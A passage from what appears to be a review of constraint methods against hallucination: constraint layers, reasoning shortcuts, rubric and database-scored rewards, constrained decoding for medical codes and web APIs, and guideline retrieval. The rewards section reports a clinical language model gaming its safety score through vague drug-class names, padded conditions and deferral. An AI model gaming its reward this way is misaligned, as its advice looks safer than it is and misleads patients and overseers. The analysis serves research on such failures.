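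The hard layer did worst on photographs of 100 kinds of everyday objects, where F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.35. One likely reason is that the network without the rule could leave an unclear photograph unlabeled, while the layer had to give every photograph a label. That would explain only part of the drop, because the layer also found slightly fewer of the right labels, 41% compared with 45%. On sudoku, the penalty beat the layer even though most of the grids it produced still broke a rule. Perhaps the layer sometimes changed a correct digit to fit a misread one, as in the example of M1 and Stage IV.

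Networks that generate artificial data tables are a different test of constraints, because their outputs have no single right answer. Stoian and Giunchiglia added a layer that moves each forbidden value to the nearest permitted one. It processes the columns in an order the developer chooses, holding earlier columns fixed. The layer eliminated violations, even in generators that had broken a rule in every row. To measure usefulness, they trained other models on the artificial data for prediction tasks. The layer improved results on all five datasets, raising F1 by up to 21.4%.

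Moving a value to the nearest permitted one is useful, but it can make the data less realistic. If a generator gives a patient a minimum haemoglobin of 12 and a maximum of 11, a layer that holds the minimum fixed sets the maximum to 12. The record now obeys the rule, but it describes a patient whose haemoglobin never changed. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) examines this kind of repair and argues that valid data need not be realistic. It focuses on rules whose margins are small compared with the overall scale of the data, where corrected values can collapse onto the boundary without any standard measure detecting it.

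### Right answers from misidentified facts

In the ROAD-R and X-ray experiments, the training data included the correct value for every label the rules mention. Developers often have labels only for the final decision and rely on the rule to teach the network the facts behind it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the example of a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The training data include only whether the car should stop. A network could learn to report a red light whenever it sees either a red light or a pedestrian. This error is called a reasoning shortcut, and the car would still stop every time it should and never break the rule.

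Now the developers add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. In an emergency with a pedestrian on the street, the network detects a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on. The network made the same error under the first rule, but it had no effect on the decision.

The first rule only weakly constrains the facts the network reports. The road can be empty or have a pedestrian, a red light, or both. When the road is empty, the network must report neither, or the car would stop. In each of the other three scenes, it can report a pedestrian, a red light, or both, and the car will stop. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of reading the scenes that always give the right decision, but only one of them is correct. More training data of the same kind can't rule out the other 26.

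The X-ray rule has the same weakness. If a network learned only from severity codes, it could call every fracture a nodule and every nodule a fracture without getting a code wrong. All 24 ways of matching the four names to the four findings give the same codes. A doctor who read the network's findings would see false statements about the patient, which count as hallucinations, even though the violation rate and the code error rate were both zero.

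Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) built rsbench, a set of tests for reasoning shortcuts, described in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. It measures how well a network identifies the underlying facts and includes a formal procedure for checking whether a task allows shortcuts. They conclude that getting networks to identify the facts reliably is "a far-from-solved problem" for both purely neural and neuro-symbolic models. Because they chose tasks that allow shortcuts, their results show that networks readily take them, but not how often this happens in practice. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) likewise reports that even the best current methods are vulnerable to shortcuts. This work doesn't establish a general rate, and such a rate might not mean much, since the risk depends on the rule and on which facts are labeled in the data.

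The most direct remedy is to label the facts as well as the decision for at least some of the images. In the car example, labelling scenes with only a pedestrian and scenes with only a red light would cut the 27 readings to 3. Labelling is expensive, particularly in medicine, where doctors have to do it. *Right for the Right Reasons* proposes a version that uses prototypes (reference examples of each fact) and needs very few labels. It reports very good results even on difficult rsbench tasks. The supporting theory assumes that images showing the same fact lie close together in the network's internal representation, which may be less true of X-ray findings that resemble each other.

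Training on several rules at once also helps. If the car's training data include emergencies, the network must report a pedestrian whenever there is one, and must not report one when there is only a red light. This leaves 4 of the 27 readings. The four differ only in whether the network reports a red light when a pedestrian is present, which affects neither rule. Dickens and colleagues mention a method that tries to detect shortcuts instead of preventing them. It combines several networks to better estimate how confident the system should be about each fact. If the networks obey the rule but disagree about the facts, the system can pass the case to a person.

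### Rewards for language models

The methods described so far need a fixed list of labels, which a free-text answer about a patient doesn't have. Developers can instead train a language model with rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring program gives each a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In "rubrics as rewards", the score comes from a checklist that experts have written or a developer has derived from a guideline. Another language model usually judges which items an answer meets.

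A hypothetical rubric for a patient with dangerously high potassium gives 5 points for stopping drugs that raise potassium, 3 for ordering a heart tracing and 2 for repeating the blood test. An answer that includes only stopping the drugs and repeating the blood test gets 7 of 10 points, a reward of 0.7. It would get the same reward if it also mentioned a kidney scan that the patient never had, because no item covers invented tests. The rubric is a soft constraint, and its coverage limits its effect on hallucination, just as coverage limits what a check can catch.

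Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, replace the human rubric with a score computed from medical databases. They began with Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each question it wrote eight answers. Software picked out the drugs and conditions in each answer and looked them up in a network of 847,392 medical entities. A second neural network, trained on those links, then computed

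score = physiological safety × plausibility of the links × (1 − severity of the worst drug interaction)

with each factor between 0 and 1. The software paired better answers with worse ones, and the training algorithm made the better ones more likely. The model then wrote new answers, and the process ran five times in all.

Both training and testing used invented cases, not real patient records. The researchers built a benchmark of 2,500 scenarios, which experts wrote from textbook patterns and pharmacological principles. They used 1,750 for training, 250 for validation and 500 for testing. They report generating 70,000 answers during training, or exactly 1,750 × 8 × 5, so the training questions evidently came from the benchmark. Clinicians without access to the training materials wrote the test scenarios, and a filter limited overlap with the training set. The researchers call validation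 on real patient records the most important next step.

The main comparison is with the same base model trained on 5,000 pairs of answers that people had ranked.

| Measure | Trained on human rankings | Rule checker, up to 3 retries | Trained on the database score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe according to the training scorer | 69.5% | 76.1% | 90.8% |
| Safe according to the rule checker | 65.2% | 82.4% | 86.4% |
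| Hallucinations according to physicians | 14.1% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

The evaluation in the first row is circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because the scorer that judged the answers also supplied the training signal. They offer the rule checker as an independent test. It shares no parameters with the scorer, but both draw on DrugBank, a database of drugs and their interactions, so an error or omission there could affect both in the same way.

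The physicians' ratings are the best evidence. Five physicians, without access to the scorer's results, checked 100 answers for each of six methods for physiologically impossible statements. This definition of hallucination would miss a plausible but invented test result. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.1% figure runs from 2.2% to 11.3%. With samples of this size, the improvement over training on human rankings is probably real, but the improvement over the rule checker could easily be chance. The paper also lists hallucination rates for more than twenty other variants of the system, which can't come from these 600 reviews.

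In a further comparison, GPT-4 did worse than the method on the safety measures but better on medical exam questions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence of how the method compares with current models.

The model can game its score, raising it without giving safer advice. Abdullah and colleagues describe three ways: naming a class of drugs instead of a specific drug, adding conditions that raise the score without changing the recommendation, and telling the patient to consult someone else. The formula shows why the first could work. Suppose an answer is rated 0.95 for safety and 0.98 for plausibility, and recommends a drug that interacts with another at a severity of 0.6. Its overall score is 0.95 × 0.98 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.37, below the 0.85 that counts as safe. If the answer names only the drug's class and the software finds no interaction, the score rises to 0.93, even though the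 patient may end up with the same drug.

The researchers did not measure how often the trained model did this. They report that it declined to make a recommendation in fewer than 0.3% of its answers, which rules out widespread refusal but not vague wording. The lower hallucination rate measured by physicians suggests that gaming doesn't explain all of the improvement, although vaguer answers would also contain fewer impossible statements. A direct test would count how often the model names specific drugs and doses before and after training.

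The finished model runs without the scorer, which makes it fast, but 13.6% of its answers on the test scenarios still triggered the rule checker, and nothing stops such an answer from reaching a user. The rules are also hard to update. When the databases add a newly discovered interaction, the developers have to retrain the scorer and then repeat all five rounds of training, which took about 43 GPU-hours for this small model. Abdullah and colleagues recommend using a rule program or the original scorer to check doubtful answers while the model is in use.

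## Rules that limit which words a model may write

Constrained decoding enforces a rule while a language model writes, so developers can change the rule without retraining the model. For example, a hospital that receives a new list of diagnosis codes only has to load it.

### Choosing a code one token at a time

ICD-10-CM, the American edition of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, has 74,719 codes in its 2026 release, according to *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026). Suppose a form has a field for one diagnosis code and the software permits only codes that exist. Before the system picks each token, a parser, which is a program that tracks the text against the permitted patterns, lists the tokens that could still lead to an existing code. The mask sets the probability of every other token to zero, the software rescales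 the remaining probabilities, and the system uses them to pick the next token.

For example, suppose a patient's type 2 diabetes has damaged both the kidneys and the eyes. The international edition has a code for diabetes with multiple complications, E11.7. The American edition has no such code, and coders record the kidney and eye damage separately, with codes that begin E11.2 and E11.3. The model has written "E11." and must choose the next digit. The probabilities in this example are invented.

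| Next digit | Meaning | Model alone | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Multiple complications (international edition only) | 60% | 0% |
| 9 | No complications | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | Kidney complications | 12% | 30% |
| 3 | Eye complications | 8% | 20% |

The model can no longer write a nonexistent code such as E11.7, but its most likely output is now a real code for a patient without complications. Billing software would have rejected E11.7, and somebody might then have checked the notes.

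*AdapTrack* (2025) describes a real case of this in programming. A model that needed a function for the rank of a matrix began to write "matrix_rank", but no function had that name. Once it had written "matrix_", the mask pushed it towards "matrix_power", a function that does something else, raising the probability of that name from 0.20% to 57.70%. The correct name began with "linalg", so the model had already made its mistake before the mask had anything to block.

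Long lists used to be hard to enforce because the parser has to work out which tokens fit at every point, and one token can cover several characters. Xu and Bouyarmane arrange the list as a tree, in which codes that start alike share a branch, and calculate in advance which tokens are permitted at each branching point. Preparing a list of 100,000 entries took 67 milliseconds. When they checked commercial services in early 2026, OpenAI accepted at most 1,000 permitted values, and Google's Gemini failed at about 120.

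### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen and colleagues divide decoding rules into three types. A format constraint fixes the shape of the output, such as a letter followed by digits, or JSON, a text format with named fields that other software can read. E11.7 would satisfy a format constraint for diagnosis codes because it has the right shape. A validity constraint also excludes answers that can't be right, such as codes missing from the list of valid codes. A reasoning constraint restricts what the model writes before it answers, for instance by making it quote the relevant notes.

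Customs codes determine the duty on imported goods. In *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) count an output that isn't a six-digit code as a "format hallucination" and a six-digit code outside the official 5,612 as a "taxonomy hallucination". A mask can prevent both, but in diagnosis coding a masked model can still choose a real code for a condition the patient doesn't have, which *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) calls a semantic hallucination.

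A validity constraint helps more when it reveals more about the answer. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint required exactly four letters. For Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca, one model correctly listed o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". With the constraint, it could not stop at three letters and wrote "oyaa". The constraint raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B, a small open model, from 53.6% to 71.0%. This 17.4-point gain is the largest the paper reports for a validity constraint. A format constraint alone left accuracy at 53.6%.

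Larger models gained less. For Qwen3.5-27B, the validity constraint added one point with four names (94.7% to 95.7%) and about four points with eight names (80.0% to 83.9%). In the researchers' examples, the model had already worked out the answer and then miscopied it. Knowing the exact length of the answer is a much stronger hint than knowing that a diagnosis code exists, which leaves 74,719 possibilities and provides no information about the patient.

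Constraining models to start with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on mathematics problems, but it reduced one model's accuracy on a set of competition problems by 6.6%.

### Why studies disagree about accuracy

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models did worse when they had to reason inside JSON than when they reasoned freely. Many people took this as evidence that constrained decoding harms reasoning. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested that claim on eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using ten to solve problems and one to extract answers. They ran each model with and without the mask, keeping the prompt and requested format the same. On the letter puzzles and school mathematics problems, models did at least as well with the mask as without it in every comparison.

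They also found the gap that Tam and colleagues reported. On the four-name puzzle, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. Both versions used a mask, so the lower score came from asking the model to reason in JSON, not from the mask.

Ray (2026) tested small models that could run on a phone or laptop and reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Constraint Tax*. In the main experiment, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each attempted 1,000 short problems. The table compares asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing it through a mask.

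| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Output has the required format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is right, whatever the format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Answer is right and software can use it | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Format is valid but the answer is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Much of the drop from 19.7% to 11.0% probably occurred because the models had no room to reason. Ray's enforced format had space only for an answer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' JSON format had a field for reasoning. On two-step arithmetic, the share of right answers fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. Only 3.3% of the unmasked outputs were both right and usable, so most of the right answers without masking came in outputs that broke the format. The models may well have used the extra text to do the arithmetic.

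Scoring explains another part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it isn't in the requested format. Under this rule, Ray's models lost only one point, from 12.0% to 11.0%. The same rule inflates some of the gains that Nguyen and colleagues report. Gemma2-9B went from 0% to 86.7% on the school mathematics problems when a mask enforced JSON, because almost none of its unmasked outputs passed the format check. Some models had written their reasoning before the JSON or had wrapped valid JSON in formatting marks, and a more lenient grader would have found right answers among these outputs. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring may seem harsh, but point out that the prompt specified the format.

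Ray's most striking result, which is harder to explain, came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry had the right format with or without the mask, but 91.5% were correct without it and only 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures with the mask, the only mistake was the length of the meeting, as when a request for 30 minutes became an entry for 180.

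A loss of room for reasoning can't be the cause, because neither version had any. A mask shouldn't have this effect by itself either, since it leaves the output unchanged if it permits everything the model was going to write. Either this mask blocked something that Ray's format check accepted, such as a different spacing or order of fields, or the two runs differed in some other way. Software could also be involved, since Ray found that the accuracy of one of the other models changed when a different program ran it, and had to patch that program to make it work. The calendar test is a good reason to measure accuracy before and after adding a mask, but it is weak evidence that masks in general make models choose worse values.

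A mask can also make a model's output worse by forbidding the words the model would normally use. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". The best of the four models could still express the right answer, but its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) similarly argues that a mask is harmful when it steers a model towards code that is valid but unlike anything the model would normally write.

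Letting the model reason before the mask applies seems to avoid most of the loss. Xu and Bouyarmane tested 24 combinations of model and classification task, using the same prompts with and without the mask, and a masked version had the highest accuracy in 21. When Qwen3-8B sorted requests to a digital assistant into categories, the mask lowered its accuracy from 72.4% to 63.0% if it answered without reasoning, but raised it from 61.0% to 73.8% if it reasoned first. In a smaller test by Ray, four models answered 40.7% of problems correctly when they reasoned freely and then put the answer into the required format, and 26.8% when they could write only the answer.

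A mask can make errors more dangerous even when it hardly changes accuracy. A calendar program will reject a malformed entry but will book a correctly formatted three-hour meeting even if the length is wrong. In Ray's main experiment, a program that acted on every valid output would have acted on a wrong answer 49.5% of the time without the mask and 88.9% of the time with it. Developers who monitor only the share of valid outputs would see it rise from 61.5% to 100% and think the system had improved.

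### Clinical codes and summaries

SNOMED CT is a large catalogue of medical concepts, each with its own numeric code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested how well three commercial models assign these codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. In one version of the test, they marked the phrases and the model only had to supply the codes from memory.

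| Model | Right code | Code does not exist | Right, among codes that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 14.3% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 19.3% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 13.6% | 52.4% |

These figures show the coverage of the rule that a code must exist, meaning the share of errors it could catch. Opus was wrong 54.7% of the time, and 13.6 of those percentage points were codes that don't exist, so the rule could have caught a quarter of its errors. Coverage was about 20% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Sonnet. The last column shows the accuracy that resampling would give if every phrase were equally likely to get a right code. A mask could do better or worse, but it would probably leave around half of Opus's codes wrong.

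The researchers work for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing system, and they used its software to re-annotate the test data. They say this favours their product. The re-annotation doesn't affect the share of nonexistent codes, since anyone can look up whether a code exists, but it may make the models look less accurate than they are.

Born and colleagues also tried a shortlist. The model picked out phrases, a search program found the five closest SNOMED CT concepts for each, and the model chose from these. The list was only in the prompt, but it prevented invented codes almost as well as a mask would have. GPT-5.2 invented none and the two Claude models invented one each. Their overall results were still poor. Opus's F1 score fell from 61.2% without the shortlist to 22.6% with it, though a second measure, based on how much of the text received the right code, rose from 9.0% to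 14.6%. The model can't choose the right code from a shortlist if the search hasn't found it.

Other researchers had much better results with shortlists. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) tested 33 models on a smaller set of codes for primary care, using results from a medical search engine as the shortlist. Most models invented almost no codes, and 28 of the 33 reached an F1 score above 0.8. Giving a model a shortlist seems to matter at least as much as restricting it to existing codes.

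Many wrong codes are near misses, and *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that these typically came from the same family as the correct code, like E11.9 in place of E11.2. A list of existing codes can't help the model choose among these neighbours, because it contains all of them, but training can help. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026), training on examples raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 18.2% to 72.6% on a test with 50 common diagnosis codes. Some of this gain came from learning to use the right format and real codes, which a mask could also have ensured.

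A clinical summary has no list of permitted answers, so a developer can't mask it in the same way. *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (Mehenni and Zouaq, 2024) used SNOMED CT to guide the wording instead. The model wrote a short summary for each medical concept in a patient's notes, and the software kept ten candidate texts as it wrote. Every ten tokens, the software scored the candidates and favoured those that mentioned related concepts and shared word pairs with the notes. This is a soft constraint because it didn't rule out any wording.

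They tested two small models on records from 400 hospital admissions. A separate language model judged how well the notes supported each short summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.83 to 0.90 for both models. Keeping several candidates without the medical scoring had already raised it to 0.85 for one model and 0.87 for the other. Hallucination was measured as the share of medical concepts in the final summary that didn't appear in the notes. Compared with a single prompt, the full method reduced this share from 45.7% to 38.0% for Phi-3, but only from 45.4% to 43.8% for Zephyr.

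These gains are modest, and no clinician checked them. The scoring rewards text that resembles the notes, and both measures also favor such text, so some improvement was expected. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the medical knowledge from the effect of copying. A summary can repeat a phrase from the notes and still attach it to the wrong date or relative.

### Web services with a complete specification

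Masks should work best where a document lists everything that is permitted. Many web services publish such a document, which gives every address a program may contact, the type of request each address accepts, and the name and type of every argument. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, wrote software that turns these documents into masks automatically. Once the model has written an address, for example, the mask permits only that address's arguments and lets the model end the list only after it has included all the required ones.

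They tested 24 open models on 395 tasks involving four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. When the models wrote the whole request, an average of 31% of their outputs used an address or request type that didn't exist. When the researchers supplied the address, 39% contained an invented argument. The masks reduced both figures to zero for every model. Correctness also rose for every model, on average from 13% to 28% for whole requests and from 26% to 57% when the address was given. The first average leaves out several models that produced no working code until the mask forced them to use the right syntax, so the comparison is imperfect. Code Llama 70B, the best open model without a mask, improved from 30% to 50% on whole requests. Results were less consistent when Miranda-Pena and colleagues used masks to prevent invented library features, varying by model on two of their three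 problem sets.

Even with a complete specification, an average of 72% of the requests written with the mask were wrong. A model can't learn from a specification which calendar the user meant, or whether an optional argument is appropriate. The masks also caused some new failures. Among models that could produce working code without a mask, the share of whole requests that ran fell from 92% to 81% with one, possibly because the mask pushed models into unfamiliar wording. On another 28 tasks taken from real software projects, 6 of 23 models became less accurate at writing whole requests, though average accuracy still improved.

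Maninger and colleagues also added the relevant parts of the specification to the prompt while keeping the mask. Average correctness on the 395 tasks rose by a further 43% when models wrote the whole request, probably because the specification helped them find the right address. When the address was already given, correctness fell by 14%. The models tended to include optional arguments just because the specification mentioned them, and the mask allowed them because they were valid.

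## Guidelines and legal sources supplied as text

Maninger and colleagues put a web service's specification in the prompt and also used a mask to block any output the specification didn't permit. Most systems that give a model a guideline or a statute only put the text in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. They have no mask because nobody can list every acceptable answer to a clinical or legal question. A short protocol fits in the prompt whole, but for a long guideline or a library of court decisions, developers usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the relevant passages and supplies only those.

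### From a long document to a prompt

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, describe a system they built for the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the mouth. It works in six steps:

1. Software cuts the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens. Neighbouring passages overlap by 64 tokens, so a sentence near a cut keeps some of its context.
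2. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. When a question arrives, the network turns it into numbers too, and the software ranks the passages by how close they are to it. A second search ranks them by shared words, which helps with exact terms such as drug names.
4. The software merges the rankings by giving each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. A passage ranked third in both gets 0.0317 points and beats one ranked first and tenth, which gets 0.0307.
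5. Another network compares the question with each of the 20 best passages, and the top five go into the prompt.
6. The language model writes its answer.

Nothing in the last step forces the answer to follow the passages, and no program checks the answer against the guideline. Suppose a hospital supplies the ninth edition of the lung-cancer staging table for the 65-year-old man. "IIB" should become much more likely, but the model may have been trained on more text that follows the eighth edition, so it can still write "IIIA". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about law. A model may have been trained on far more text about a general rule than about the exception that governs the case, and may follow its training instead of the retrieved passage.

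The search can also miss the right passage, and then the model never receives the rule. A mask or a check on finished output applies the same rule every time.

Developers accept these weaknesses because text is easy to supply. They don't have to turn the guideline into code, and they can put open-ended standards such as "reasonable" into the prompt unchanged.

### The oral-cancer benchmark

Vollmer and colleagues wrote 50 questions about the guideline: 22 on facts, 17 on the strength of a recommendation or its evidence, and 11 on clinical decisions. Five models answered every question twice, once with the five retrieved passages and once without. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a key taken from the guideline, without being told which answers came from retrieval. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged a hallucination if an answer contradicted the key or established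 knowledge, or contained made-up specifics.

| Model | Accuracy: without → with guideline | Hallucinated answers: without → with | Traceable citations, with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 26% → 2% | 65% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 36% → 4% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 64% → 4% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 58% → 6% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 → 4.48 | 28% → 4% | 89% |

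In total, hallucinated answers fell from 106 of 250 (42%) to 10 (4%). Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on average, mostly in the three weaker models. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance. A traceable citation points to a passage the software supplied. Without the guideline, the rate of traceable citations was necessarily 0% for every model, because the models had no passages to cite.

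The benchmark graded answers against the same guideline that it supplied to some of the models. About a third of the questions asked how strongly this guideline recommends something. The prompt told every model to give recommendation grades where possible, so a model without the guideline had a reason to guess, and a wrong guess could count as a hallucination. The prompt also told models to admit uncertainty, but that evidently didn't prevent wrong guesses. The 42% therefore measures how often models misstated one German guideline, and is much weaker evidence of how often they would give a patient dangerous advice. The guideline also dates from March 2021, so an answer based on later evidence could have lost marks.

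Three surgeons also rated the answers. The researchers deleted all citations so that the surgeons wouldn't know which answers had used the guideline, but when asked to guess, the surgeons were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses. Their ratings may therefore reflect what they expected of retrieval. The AI judge isn't a fully independent check, since the researchers validated it by showing that its scores agreed with the surgeons'.

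The measured effect also depends on who identifies the hallucinations. In an earlier round, the surgeons found hallucinations in 5.3% of the answers that Qwen3 wrote without the guideline, whereas the judge later found them in 64%, using almost the same definition. The surgeons gave Qwen3's answers an average accuracy of 2.62, between "mostly incorrect" and "partially correct", so they saw plenty of errors but rarely called them hallucinations. In that round, a version of GPT-5 with access to the guideline hallucinated in 7.3% of its answers, more often than three of the four models without the guideline or any other added source. Vollmer and colleagues say the two sets of figures are not directly comparable and rely on the later one.

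The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The judge found a large drop in hallucinations in all five models. On 25 further questions about the same guideline, hallucinations fell from 32% to 1%, and on 20 questions about a guideline for bone death in the jaw, they fell from 40% to 4%. Retrieval also shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, which left less room for false statements, but the drop in hallucinations remained large after the researchers adjusted for length. The stronger models also became clearly more accurate on the 25 further questions, with DeepSeek rising from 3.68 to 4.92, so even a strong model apparently benefits when it doesn't already know the answer.

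The search placed the right section among the five passages for 92% of the questions. When DeepSeek received the right section directly, its accuracy averaged 4.96 and the judge found no hallucinations. This result covers only one model and fairly direct questions, but it suggests that a good model will nearly always follow the right text when given it. If so, many of the remaining errors come from the search, and better search could remove them without stricter enforcement.

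### Copying the guideline instead of rewriting it

A developer can turn part of this process into a hard constraint by not letting the model write the answer. In *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026), the software numbers the lines of a guideline, the model replies with the numbers of the relevant lines, and ordinary code copies those lines to the screen. The model can't invent a dose, because every word the doctor reads comes from the guideline, but it still chooses which lines the doctor sees.

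The tests used 96 questions about short emergency protocols from University College London Hospital, 50 about longer guidelines, mostly on cancer, from an NHS trust in Somerset, and 500 about national guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). For the London questions, three clinicians compared GPT-OSS-120B's answers with the original guidelines. They also rated a second method, in which the model copied the smallest set of sentences that would answer the question safely.

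| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the question | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Complete, with nothing unnecessary | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

When asked how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, the second method gave the main drugs but left out follow-up with a cardiologist and the medicine that protects the stomach from those drugs. A doctor who relied on such an answer could harm the patient even though nothing in it is false.

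The difference probably comes more from the instructions than from the line numbers. The prompt for line numbers asked for as many relevant lines as possible, including any the model was unsure about. The other prompt asked for as few sentences as possible. Generous selection works on a one-page protocol but produces too much text on a long document. On the NICE guidelines, GPT-5 mini selected an average of 441 words per question, while the reference answers averaged 28. On these longer documents, another method usually found more of the relevant medical terms. In that method, the model first drafted an answer from memory and then picked out guideline sentences that supported, corrected or added to it.

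Ive and colleagues describe line selection as eliminating hallucination. It rules out invented wording, but the 4.2% of answers that were irrelevant were still genuine guideline text. A copied line can also mislead if the model leaves out the exception printed below it. The study didn't measure hallucinations or include a system that paraphrases the guideline, so it can't show how many false statements copying prevents. The three clinicians were also among the paper's authors.

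### Instructions that a model did not follow

In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) let a language model write freely and tried to control it with instructions. Their system estimates the risk that a patient in intensive care with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and the language model explains the estimate to the doctor. The prompt contained the factors behind the estimate, the patient's measurements and notes, related SNOMED CT concepts, and a small knowledge base of clinical thresholds. It also set rules for the whole explanation and for each section.

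The language model still added claims it could not have derived from any of the five sources. The clearest example came from gemma3:4b, a very small model. The record used 1 for a drug the patient was receiving and 0 for one the patient wasn't, and the prompt explained this. In some runs the model wrote that the patient was on dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, even though both entries were 0.

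In response, the researchers now use ordinary code to write the sections that list the risk factors and measurements, and a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, to write the rest. They found the larger model more reliable but warn that it can still hallucinate.

The study doesn't report a hallucination rate. Another language model rated 30 explanations generated from the same data and gave them an average of 0.76 out of 1 for faithfulness to the inputs. It gave 0.75 to plain text listing the factors and their effects, which left little room for invention, so the score can't be read as the share of true statements. The study shows that a clear written rule can fail on a simple fact. Both models are small, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen with a leading one.

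### What models already follow without the text

Supplying a guideline helps only if the model would otherwise have departed from it. In May 2026, Liu, Liang and colleagues asked the free versions of four chatbots for dietary advice for 36 invented patients with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), without supplying a guideline (*Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice*, 2026). Three clinicians checked each answer against seven points from international guidelines, without knowing which chatbot had written it. ChatGPT averaged 7.00, Claude 6.97, DeepSeek 6.94 and Qwen 6.44.

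Web search was on where the service offered it, so some of the chatbots may have looked up the guidelines. The prompt also asked about protein, meal frequency and foods to avoid, which are among the topics on the checklist, so a patient who only asked what to eat might have received a less complete answer.

A supplied guideline could hardly have raised the scores of three of the four chatbots. Of the 144 answers, 17 contained a major error, and 16 of those concerned patients recovering from hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Guidelines recommend that these patients eat 1.2 to 1.5 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day, and warn against routinely restricting protein, which can cause muscle loss. Qwen made a major error in 11 of its 12 answers about these patients, mostly by setting the protein target too low or advising the patient to cut protein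 if symptoms returned. Retrieving one paragraph of the guidelines might have prevented most of these errors.

A high score didn't guarantee a safe answer. DeepSeek met all seven checklist points in 35 of 36 cases, by majority vote of the reviewers, but made major errors in four. In three of those four, it told patients to limit fluids without a good reason, an error the checklist didn't cover.

*How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* (Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu, 2026) tested four models in late 2025 on 26 yes/no questions drawn from a guideline on saving the living tissue inside a damaged tooth, putting each question to them 36 times. The models agreed with the guideline 91% to 97% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, but they differed in the mistakes they made. When the right answer was no, GPT-5 wrongly said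 yes about 15% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.6% of the time. A false yes could lead a dentist to preserve tissue that the guideline says can't be saved, and a false no could lead to an unnecessary root canal.

These results differ sharply from the oral-cancer benchmark, where the judge found hallucinations in 26–64% of answers written without the guideline. The kind of question probably explains much of the gap. Many publications repeat the basic advice on protein in cirrhosis, but few repeat the grade that a German committee gave to one recommendation. Public training data is even less likely to contain local rules, such as whom to call for urgent drainage of fluid from the abdomen, which one of the London questions asks. As models improve, retrieval should matter less for well-known principles but remain necessary for obscure or local facts. Retrieval also lets a doctor trace an answer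 to its source, which Vollmer and colleagues expect to stay useful even if the gains in accuracy disappear.

### Legal research tools and false citations

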